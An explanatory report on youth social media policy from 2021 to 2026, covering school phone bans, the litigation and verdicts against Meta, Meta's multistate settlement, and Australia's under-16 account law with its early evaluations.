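"Phone ban" covers very different policies. Of the 20 restrictive schools in the English comparison, 16 let pupils keep switched-off phones in their bags. Weak enforcement can't fully explain the small effects, because average scores hardly moved even in American schools that used pouches, one of the strictest rules. The four English schools that put phones out of pupils' reach also did no better than the permissive ones, but four schools are too few for a firm conclusion.

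Schools' rules before the ban, and the rules at comparison schools, probably matter more. Among pouch schools whose teachers answered a survey, 62% had already told pupils to keep phones out of sight. Schools without pouches were also tightening their rules. Their teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 48 points at pouch schools. The national studies therefore measure the gain from a strict rule over a mixture of looser ones. Beland and Murphy studied schools that banned phones in 2012 or earlier, so their result may reflect a sharper change in rules, though phones were less capable then.

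Pupils without phones can still distract themselves by watching videos on school laptops or talking to each other. *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (IRTIS, 2026), by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, analysed data from 21 countries. It found that bans were associated with less distraction, but in several countries also with more disruption in lessons and lower maths scores. This doesn't show that bans cause disruption, because schools with disruptive pupils may be more likely to ban phones.

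The length of a study also affects what it finds. Florida's test scores rose in the second year, after the initial rise in suspensions, so a one-year study would have found mostly negative effects. Even the longest American results cover only three years, which is too short to follow pupils who never had phones at school.

Researchers also disagree about scores in Brazil and Chile, where the designs differed. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans*, by Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, compared Rio schools that already had strict rules before the 2023 ban with similar schools that did not. Phone use fell substantially, and Allcott's team reports that scores improved. In Chile, rules for individual classrooms cut phone use modestly and did not measurably raise scores.

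### Why schools moved before legislators acted on platforms

Schools already had authority over what pupils do during the school day. A head teacher could announce a phone rule for the next term without defining a social platform or getting a company to cooperate. Schools know their pupils' ages, so they also avoided the age checks that have troubled every attempt to set age limits for accounts.

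Phone distraction was also easy for teachers to see, and in one survey 72% of American high school teachers called it a major problem in their classrooms. Teachers couldn't see whether Instagram was making a pupil depressed. Supporters of a school rule could therefore base their case on distraction while researchers were still disputing the effect on mental health. Florida's law nevertheless cited trends in mental health and cyberbullying. In October 2025, Figlio and Özek wrote that they knew of no earlier causal evidence on the effects of a national, state or district ban.

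Bans were cheap and popular with adults. Phone pouches cost about $25,000 for a school of 1,000 pupils, and a rule that phones stay in bags requires no purchase. In a 2024 survey by the largest American teachers' union, 90% of teachers favoured banning phones during class and 83% favoured a whole-day ban. Education Week (2025) reported that three-quarters of American adults supported a ban in class, but 44% wanted one for the whole day. One in ten pupils supported banning phones in school, but pupils had little say.

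The strongest objection came from parents who wanted to reach their children in an emergency. Fortune (2025) quoted Tinya Brown, whose daughter attended Apalachee High School in Georgia, where a shooting killed two pupils and two teachers in September 2024. She said parents knew what was happening only through text messages. Many states responded by allowing phones in emergencies. Other opponents wanted to leave the decision to local schools. Michigan's House of Representatives defeated a bill on those grounds in July 2025, but the state had a rule by February 2026.

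Schools and governments could also reverse their phone policies. New York City dropped its ban on phones in schools in 2015, and ten years later New York State banned them for the whole school day. Some schools have cancelled their Yondr accounts. Being able to reverse a policy makes it less risky to act on weak evidence, since a school that dislikes the results can go back to its old rule.

Governments found it easier to act quickly partly because the rules restrict pupils and require almost nothing of the companies. Florida's 2023 law went further than most by requiring school districts to block social media on their own networks and teach older pupils about its effects. But it didn't require Instagram or TikTok to change their feeds, and pupils could still open either app on the way home. Governments recognised the harm of distraction in class with binding rules from 2018, but school rules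 are a poor measure of how long societies took to recognise the effects of the platforms themselves.

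## 2021 to 2026: company documents, jury verdicts and the Meta settlement

School phone rules did not change Instagram or TikTok. American lawyers and state officials sued over the products themselves, and much of their evidence came from the companies' own files, which began to reach the public in September 2021. By the end of August 2026, two juries had found against Meta over harm to young people, and the company had agreed to pay most American states up to $18 billion.

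### What Instagram's researchers asked teenagers

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook, as Meta was then called, until 2021. Before leaving she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which later went to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper published a story about Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021, and in October Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee under her own name.

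In 2019, while academics were arguing over public surveys about social media in general, the company's researchers were asking teenagers specifically about Instagram. In one survey, teenagers said which of 12 problems they had recently had, such as loneliness, anxiety or worry about their bodies. Those who reported a problem then said whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference. Among girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. A slide for colleagues read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

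Another study surveyed about 2,500 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans traced the thoughts to Instagram.

Facebook replied that the newspaper had misread the research. Its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, wrote that body image was the only one of the 12 problems on which more of the affected girls said "worse" than "better", and that some of the work had involved only 40 teenagers. The company also pointed out that about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 25 people, had said their suicidal thoughts began on Instagram.

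Facebook was right that the one in three was a share of girls who already disliked their bodies, not of all girls. National Public Radio reported that the figure rested on about 150 respondents, so the true share among such girls could plausibly be between a quarter and two-fifths. Teenagers' own accounts are also weak evidence of cause, but this is equally true of the 11 problems on which their answers favoured Instagram.

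The documents were much better evidence of what people inside the company believed. Some of its researchers thought the product was hurting some girls and told their colleagues, but parents and outside scientists didn't know this. In 2008 an American task force had asked social networks to share anonymised data with researchers. Thirteen years later, the public learned of Instagram's findings only because an employee had copied them. Six months before the story appeared, Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health.

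Courts can more easily hold a seller responsible if it knew of a danger and kept quiet about it. In November 2021 a group of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people.

### Section 230 and claims about design

Until then, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 had stopped most such cases early. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Congress wanted sites to be able to delete some posts without becoming legally responsible for the rest. As a result, if a girl starved herself after seeing posts that praised thinness, her parents could blame whoever wrote the posts but could rarely sue the platform.

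Plaintiffs got round this by suing over features the companies had built, such as endless feeds, autoplay and late-night notifications, rather than over posts written by users. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men who had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the filter was Snap's own work.

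Instagram is a harder case because an endless feed would be harmless without posts. Meta could argue that a girl would not have been hurt without the posts she saw, and that the law protects it from claims about posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this reasoning in a Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) ruling that November. She noted that courts had repeatedly refused to grant immunity merely because posts were one cause of an injury. Meta could still tell the jury that posts were to blame, but the case could go to trial because the plaintiff had evidence that features which drew her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor.

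The distinction works well for autoplay and notifications, which operate the same way whatever the posts contain, but less well for the software that picks what each user sees, because its output is a selection of posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects, though it left open how far that protection extends to feeds driven only by users' behaviour.

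Design claims could therefore limit speech as well as products. *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, raises this concern and notes that the theory may help future plaintiffs even if an appeals court overturns the first verdict. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP cites a 2026 decision by Massachusetts's highest court, in the state's case against Meta, as support for the same distinction.

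### New Mexico's verdict and the judge's order

The first two verdicts came in the same week of March 2026. New Mexico argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury found thousands of violations of state law, each counted separately towards a penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The penalty therefore reflects how often Meta broke the law and is not an estimate of how much illness followed.

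In early August, after a second phase of the trial, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricted the company's AI chatbots and required warnings on the platforms. Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, about what 13-year-olds in Bradford spend on all social media, so the limit would mostly affect heavy users. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend six hours a day on the apps for half the month. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

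### The Los Angeles verdict and what it shows about cause

The plaintiff in the second trial was a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, below the platforms' minimum age of 13, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". Her case was the first social media addiction case in the United States to reach a jury, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The centre represented her and also represents families who blame AI products for harm to their children. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

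Jurors heard about a month of evidence, including testimony from Zuckerberg. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, they found both companies liable and awarded the plaintiff $3 million in damages. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported that ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the plaintiff, one more than California requires.

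The jury could award damages on either of two grounds. The first was that a company had been negligent in designing or running its platform and that this had harmed K.G.M. For the second, failure to warn, the *Verdict Form for Meta* required jurors to decide whether the company had failed to warn adequately of the danger, whether a reasonable platform operator would have given such a warning, and whether the failure was "a substantial factor" in causing her harm. The jury found against both companies on both grounds. Because of Section 230, the judge had told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had watched.

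A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Meta's lawyers pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Jurors could accept both points and still find Meta liable. They made Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which divides the blame between the two companies but doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of her distress.

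YouTube had a stronger defence than its 30% share suggests. Its data showed the plaintiff had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average since the feed launched in 2020. But she had used YouTube since early childhood, long before Shorts existed, and autoplay was also part of her case.

Ten jurors thought it more likely than not that these products had contributed to K.G.M.'s problems. That is a finding about one person, whereas the studies cover whole populations. The jurors could be right even if social media barely affects the average teenager. They could also be wrong, because they had to judge from testimony without a comparison group. Either way, the verdict does little to explain why depression rose among American girls after 2012.

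The verdict does show that a jury can find a platform's design dangerous and its maker careless, and thousands of other plaintiffs were waiting to make the same argument. The companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June and again rejected the Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. A Meta spokesperson told MediaPost that the plaintiff's theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

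### The states' case

Dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023, most of them together in federal court. Unlike K.G.M., California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, the first four states to go to trial, accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws, mainly by misleading the public about how safe its products were. A group of 29 states also accused it of violating COPPA, the 1998 children's privacy law, by knowingly collecting data from under-13s without a parent's consent and using the data to train AI.

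Neither claim required the states to show how much depression Instagram had caused. A company can mislead parents about a product whose average effect is small, and it can collect a ten-year-old's data without making the child ill. Meta argued that it couldn't have misled anyone about "social media addiction", because psychiatry does not recognise that condition.

School districts also sued to recover what they had spent on pupils' mental health. The first of those cases came from Breathitt County in rural Kentucky and was meant to represent more than 1,200 others, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*. All four companies settled it in May, with Meta last, less than a month before the June trial date. That left the states' case as the next large test.

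The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted on the stand that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had used them in early tests. Cutler (2026) reported in *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* that other witnesses had described tools that Meta knew to be ineffective, or even "designed to fail". This testimony bore directly on the claim that Meta had misled people. Zuckerberg was still due to testify when the two sides settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week.

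Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not prove that its products caused harm. It does give some idea of what Meta thought a loss might cost. Meta said the four states wanted up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. A court was unlikely to award that much, but $18 billion is 1.3% of it, so even a company certain of its innocence could sensibly settle to avoid a small chance of a very large award. Meta also avoided several more weeks of public testimony.

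### What Meta agreed to

Under the terms that Meta (2026) published, users under 18 in the participating states may spend up to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Private messages are exempt from both.

Meta will mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., hide the number of likes, and prompt teenagers to pause after every 15 minutes of continuous use. It will block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up. Teenagers, or parents on their behalf, will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised and turn off autoplay. Within a year Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy.

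Some of the deal depends on Meta's competitors. TikTok and YouTube would each have to adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make a payment to match the part Meta is holding back.

| Term | From the start | If TikTok and YouTube both join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours, Facebook and Instagram combined | 1 hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
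| How long those two limits last | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's payment, spread over 10 years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Under the tighter daily limit, a teenager who splits her time equally between Facebook and Instagram could still have two hours, but one who uses only Instagram would lose half her allowance.

News reports gave different totals for the settlement, mostly because they counted different things. The maximum in court papers is $16.68 billion, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*. Several states announced $17.1 billion, which includes another $459 million for old privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. A separate Texas agreement for about $1 billion brings the total to roughly $18 billion.

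California will receive the most, up to $2.2 billion. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, questioned lawyers on the details and quickly approved the agreement with the 29 states in her court, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### Criticisms of the settlement

Many critics thought the settlement was too small. The payment equals three or four months of Meta's profit, according to *Meta settles for $18 billion in claims*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, compared it with revenue. Spread over ten years, even the full $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general said the other states had settled for "peanuts".

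New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won. It is weaker on warnings and chatbots, which Meta's list of terms does not mention. It is stricter on time limits, allowing two hours a day compared with an average of three under New Mexico's order, and it includes a night block. Meta has also agreed to the settlement, whereas it could contest New Mexico's order.

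A bigger weakness is that the deal does little about some of the features the Los Angeles jury heard about. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it doesn't address infinite scroll. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off, and the personalised feed remains the default. In Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, objected that the agreement relies too heavily on parents when companies should design safe products. Mosseri's testimony supports her objection, since optional tools do little if few people use them. The objection applies less to the time limit and the night block, which stay in place unless a parent acts.

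The public may never learn how well the changes work. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years and can inspect Meta's internal data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Meta will also fund a research foundation and give it data from users who consent. This gives outside scientists more access than they had before Haugen's disclosures, though users who consent may differ from those who don't.

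Privacy and free-speech groups worried instead that the settlement goes too far. Meta can't identify teenagers without checking adults too, and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that every user would face intrusive age checks. It also objected to limiting all children's access regardless of their individual needs. For example, a gay teenager in a hostile home may have good reasons to want more than two hours and may not want to ask a parent for permission.

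In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) argued that the First Amendment would bar legislators from imposing many rules of this kind, so states obtained them through private agreements that the affected users, including children, had no real chance to challenge. She also found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors.

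Meta has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to the same limits. If only Facebook and Instagram limit teenagers' time, teenagers can move to TikTok. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, noted that equal rules would remove that disadvantage. But Meta's argument that teenagers switch between apps is also plausible. In the 2020 deactivation trial, adults who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before. A teenager who spends an hour each on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube would never reach Meta's limit.

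### TikTok's deal and the remaining cases

TikTok has repeatedly settled cases before juries could hear the evidence. In August 2026 it was finalising settlements in three more addiction cases close to trial, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation* (2026). The same month it paid $400 million to settle a federal children's privacy suit. Alabama was due to become the first state to take its claims against TikTok before a jury on 28 September, but the company settled the Friday before.

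The Alabama agreement resembles Meta's, with a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., but it covers teenagers in only one state. The state will receive $116.2 million, by Keller's reading of the document, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. This gives Alabama's officials a financial interest in what other states decide, just as Meta's agreement gave nearly every state an interest in what TikTok and YouTube do. Keller called TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" beside Meta's. The two-hour limit is also looser than the one-hour limit that would help to release the rest of Meta's money. Huamani (2026) reported in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* that TikTok had not publicly answered Meta's call to join its standard.

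New Mexico won the largest judgment against Meta in 2026, $25 billion, in a case about data privacy rather than children's mental health. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Florida was still pursuing its child safety case in November.

Meta's settlement also did not resolve the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, as EPIC noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Those suits depend heavily on the Los Angeles appeal, because many will fail if higher courts decide that Section 230 covers features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The limits on Facebook and Instagram would probably survive such a ruling, because Meta accepted them in a court-approved agreement.

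## 2023 to 2026: minimum ages for social media accounts

The Meta settlement allowed American 13-year-olds to stay on Instagram, with a limit of two hours a day. Australia had already gone further. Since 10 December 2025, the largest platforms there have had to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Evaluations of the first year found that most children who had accounts before the law still had one.

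### American states and the First Amendment

Utah's governor signed the first of the recent American laws in March 2023. It would have required platforms to check every Utah user's age, get a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account, and lock minors out overnight. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued that December, and legislators replaced the law in 2024 before it took effect. Other states passed similar laws, and NetChoice challenged those too.

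| State | Rule | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2023: parental consent under 18. 2024: age checks, and limits on features such as autoplay for minors | A federal judge blocked the 2024 version in September 2024 |
| Arkansas | Parental consent under 18 | A federal judge blocked it in August 2023 and struck it down in March 2025 |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, parental consent at 14 and 15 | A federal judge blocked it in June 2025, and an appeals court let the state enforce it from that November |
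| Mississippi | Parental consent under 18 | The Supreme Court declined to block it in August 2025, though Justice Kavanaugh thought it probably unconstitutional |

Of these, only Florida's is a true minimum-age law, since the others let a parent say yes.

The First Amendment protects children's speech as well as adults'. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had shown only a correlation between the games and aggression. The Utah judge applied the same reasoning and found that Utah had not established a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health. American legislators therefore need stronger evidence to restrict children's access to social media than the Surgeon General needed to issue a warning. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, but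 states have long been allowed to keep pornography from children, and most Instagram posts are legal for a 14-year-old to read.

### How the Australian law works

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, and its parliament introduced and passed the Social Media Minimum Age bill in November 2024. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, describes the government-commissioned study behind the bill. The study found that about 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70% had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. These figures measure exposure to risks, not how many children became ill as a result.

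The law covers services whose significant purpose is social interaction and that let users connect with one another and post. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, the online safety regulator's guide to the law, the minister narrowed the definition in March 2026 to services that also have certain recommendation or logged-in features. Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt. The regulator considers ten large platforms covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Its view isn't binding, because only a court or the minister can settle whether a service is covered.

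Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. A child may still watch YouTube or read public posts without logging in, so the law restricts posting, following and personalised feeds more than viewing.

The law doesn't list the steps platforms must take. To win a fine in court, eSafety must show what a platform could have done, how well that would have worked, what it would have cost, and what the platform did instead. This lets companies adopt better technology as it appears, but it makes each case slow to build. The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of them by the middle of 2026. It announced its first penalty on 9 December, the day before the law's anniversary. TikTok was fined A$364,000 for allegedly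 withholding documents, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026).

The maximum fine began at A$49.5 million. Cyber Daily's *Australia doubles social media ban fines as eSafety gets greater powers* (2026) reported in June that the government planned to double it. By December it was A$109.2 million, roughly Meta's revenue for every three and a half hours of 2025.

### Checking ages

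Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. There are three main kinds. Verification relies on a document such as a passport. Estimation usually uses software to guess an age from a selfie. Inference uses data the platform already holds, such as how long the account has existed and who the user's friends are.

Each method of checking age fails in a different way. An identity document doesn't prove that the person using it is its owner. One 15-year-old told the news agency AAP, whose report The Queenslander carried, that after Instagram removed her she scanned her mother's ID and got back in as a 53-year-old. Face estimates can easily be off by a year or more, so a platform that passes only people who look well over 16 will make many 16- and 17-year-olds find a document, while one that passes anyone who looks about 16 will let in plenty of 15-year-olds. Inferring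 age from an account's history doesn't work for new accounts, which have none.

A government trial concluded in 2025 that such age-checking methods can be private and effective if platforms deploy them properly and probably in combination. Many platforms did not deploy them properly. eSafety's compliance report *Social Media Minimum Age* (March 2026) described platforms inviting children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check. Some let a child repeat the same check until they passed. If a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt is independent, a 15-year-old allowed five attempts will get through about two times in three.

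### The regulator's figures

In January 2026 eSafety reported that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by the middle of December. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the total must include many duplicate and dormant accounts. By March platforms had blocked another 300,000 or so. Meta (2026) reported more than 750,000 removals by 30 June, over 500,000 of them in the run-up to the law, and 1.5 million by the end of November. Either Meta's checks improved considerably in those five months or it was repeatedly removing some of the same children.

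Surveys are a better guide to how many children lost access. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) interviewed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the law began and again about three months later.

| Measure | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on any of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Has a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Has a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
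| Has a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Has an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used any of the ten in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of the child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The change on Instagram is small enough that it could be due to chance. About one in five account-holders no longer had an account, a real but modest effect for a law meant to remove them all. News reports at the anniversary mostly repeated that more than four in five children were still using the platforms. That figure overstates the failure because it dates from March and April and includes children who watched YouTube without an account, which the law allows.

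The study followed the same children, which is a strength, but it had no comparison group of older teenagers. The regulator was also evaluating a law it enforces, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report. The true fall could be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because Meta was already removing accounts during the first interviews.

An earlier survey of 898 parents found a steeper fall in the share of children with an account, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The children's answers are probably closer to the truth, because parents had to remember whether their child had an account earlier, and by March and April a third of them didn't know that their child had been on social media in the past month.

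Most children who still had accounts had not needed to do anything clever to keep them. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or over. Using a VPN, which disguises the user's location, was less common.

### Two independent studies

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), published in the *BMJ* in June 2026, was the first peer-reviewed evaluation of the law. The researchers surveyed 436 teenagers aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. They compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be alike in almost every way except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would suggest that the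 law had an effect.

They found no clear jump in daily use at 16. The estimated gap was 5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost nothing. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included in that comparison. The team had designed the study to detect a halving of daily use, from 90% to 45%, so it would probably have missed a fall of 10 points. Some of those just over 16 at the second survey had been 15 when the law began, and any who lost accounts then would have made the gap look smaller.

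The simpler figures are slightly more favourable to the law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. This is roughly what one would expect if the law had some effect on 14- and 15-year-olds, but the oldest group had only 100 people, and the participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them from New South Wales.

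The study is more informative about why so little changed. More than 85% of the under-16s still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts, and about a third of those users had faced no age check. The most common check was a question about the user's age. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and only 2% to 3% had used a VPN. When asked about possible substitutes, more teenagers thought their time on messaging apps had risen than thought it had fallen, but more thought their time with AI companions, chatbots used as friends or confidants, had fallen than thought it had risen.

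Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) summarised the second study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* on 7 December 2026. Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, 60 had received a request to verify their age, and 105 had kept or created at least one account since the law took effect, so at least 26 had lost one account and still had another. Daily social media use was similar to that of a group surveyed earlier.

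With a sample this size, the 77% who still had an account could be from about 70% to 84% of the age group, even if the researchers had picked the teenagers at random. The comparison of daily use is weaker because it involves different teenagers surveyed almost two and a half years apart, in February 2024 and July 2026. The two surveys could look the same even if use had risen in the meantime and the law had then pushed it back down. If use had been falling, the law might have had no effect or even increased it. The finding about accounts doesn't depend on the earlier group, and it agrees with the regulator's.

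### Whose failure?

Ministers blamed the companies. CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, saying in March that the laws were not failing, but that "big tech is failing to obey the laws." CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reported that by the anniversary the government was accusing platforms of complying slowly to discourage other countries from following. The companies had a motive, since they opposed the law and Australia is a small market compared with the countries watching it. Unlimited retries and missing age checks are consistent with the accusation, but also with ordinary reluctance to spend money on turning customers away, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

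The platforms urged caution about the early data on Australia's under-16 ban while the government was considering tougher powers, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. Their caution was reasonable, because nearly all the data then came from the first three months. Their warning that the law would push teenagers towards unregulated parts of the internet also has some support. Use of Pinterest, which is not on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, though Pinterest is a mainstream platform.

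The AVP Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, read the *BMJ* study differently. In *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, it argued that platforms had barely switched age checks on, so nobody had tested the law. Its members would profit from stricter checks, but on this it seems right. Amrit Kaur Purba, who does not have that commercial interest, made much the same point in a commentary on the study quoted in Psychiatric News: "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one."

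The government also compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is fair in that many teenagers drink before they legally can, and few people think shops should therefore be allowed to sell them beer. But a shop assistant looks at each customer, whereas half the children who kept accounts had never had to prove their age. A drinking age also applies mostly to children who haven't started drinking, while more than half of Australians aged 10 to 15 already had accounts when the law came in.

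### Countries that followed

Other governments acted before the results were known. In 2023 France passed a law requiring parental consent for under-15s, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law, which reserves much of the regulation of large platforms to Brussels. By June 2026 the National Assembly had passed a new bill to bar under-15s from accounts, with provisions for parental consent, according to Barnes and colleagues. They also list similar proposals in Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia. The European Parliament called for age limits in a November 2025 resolution, and the European Commission was studying Australia's law.

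Britain announced in June 2026 that it would stop platforms from offering services to under-16s, broadly following Australia's approach but with additional restrictions. Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand have also introduced or considered limits.

Australia has since passed a second kind of law, a digital duty of care, which parliament approved in its last sitting week of 2026. It will require online services to protect children from content that glorifies eating disorders, crime or extremism, and to let users turn off algorithmic feeds. It comes into force in November 2027, with fines that could run into billions of dollars. Because it will apply to the product whoever is using it, a 14-year-old who gets past an age check should still benefit.

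### Objections

To find users under 16, a platform has to check some people who are over 16, and may end up checking everyone. The Australian law limits what information platforms may collect and doesn't let them make a government ID the only option. Even so, collected documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Estimating age from a user's face avoids storing documents but makes more mistakes near the cut-off.

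Australia's Human Rights Commission argued that excluding young people may cut them off from friends, information and support, according to AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use*. The same article cites an Adelaide University study of more than 100,000 pupils, which found that up to 12.5 hours of social media a week was associated with better well-being and that having no access could be as harmful as heavy use. But the study is correlational. A child with no account may be lonely because all their classmates have one, or may already have been isolated. In either case, the finding would tell us little about a country where few children have accounts, and after a year of the law Australia is not such a country. In eSafety's survey, about two-thirds of children thought the law had not affected them, and a small proportion felt less connected.

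Critics again argued that the evidence was weak. Hannah Jarman, a Deakin University researcher, told AAP that there was no strong evidence of great harm to most people, and that she preferred the duty of care. Her survey found that more than nine in ten 12-to-17-year-olds reported no change in their use, but some of them were 16 or 17 and so not covered by the law. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the assumptions behind the ban. Teenagers who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, which fits the case for delay, but most of the sample intended to keep using it after the law took effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*.

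A partly enforced law can also leave some children worse off than no law. Platforms base their protections for teenagers on the age given on the account, so a 14-year-old who now claims to be an adult may lose them. She is also less likely to tell her parents. The rise in parents who didn't know about their child's use appeared only among parents of girls and of 10-to-12-year-olds.

### Acting after the habit has formed

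Part of Australia's difficulty comes from the 20 years before the law, when platforms hardly enforced their own minimum age of 13. A girl who joined at nine by claiming to be 13 would appear in the platform's records as 16 when she was 12. Acting only on accounts with a declared age under 16 would miss her. Ten months before the law took effect, eSafety warned about relying on users to declare their age truthfully (Medianet, 2025).

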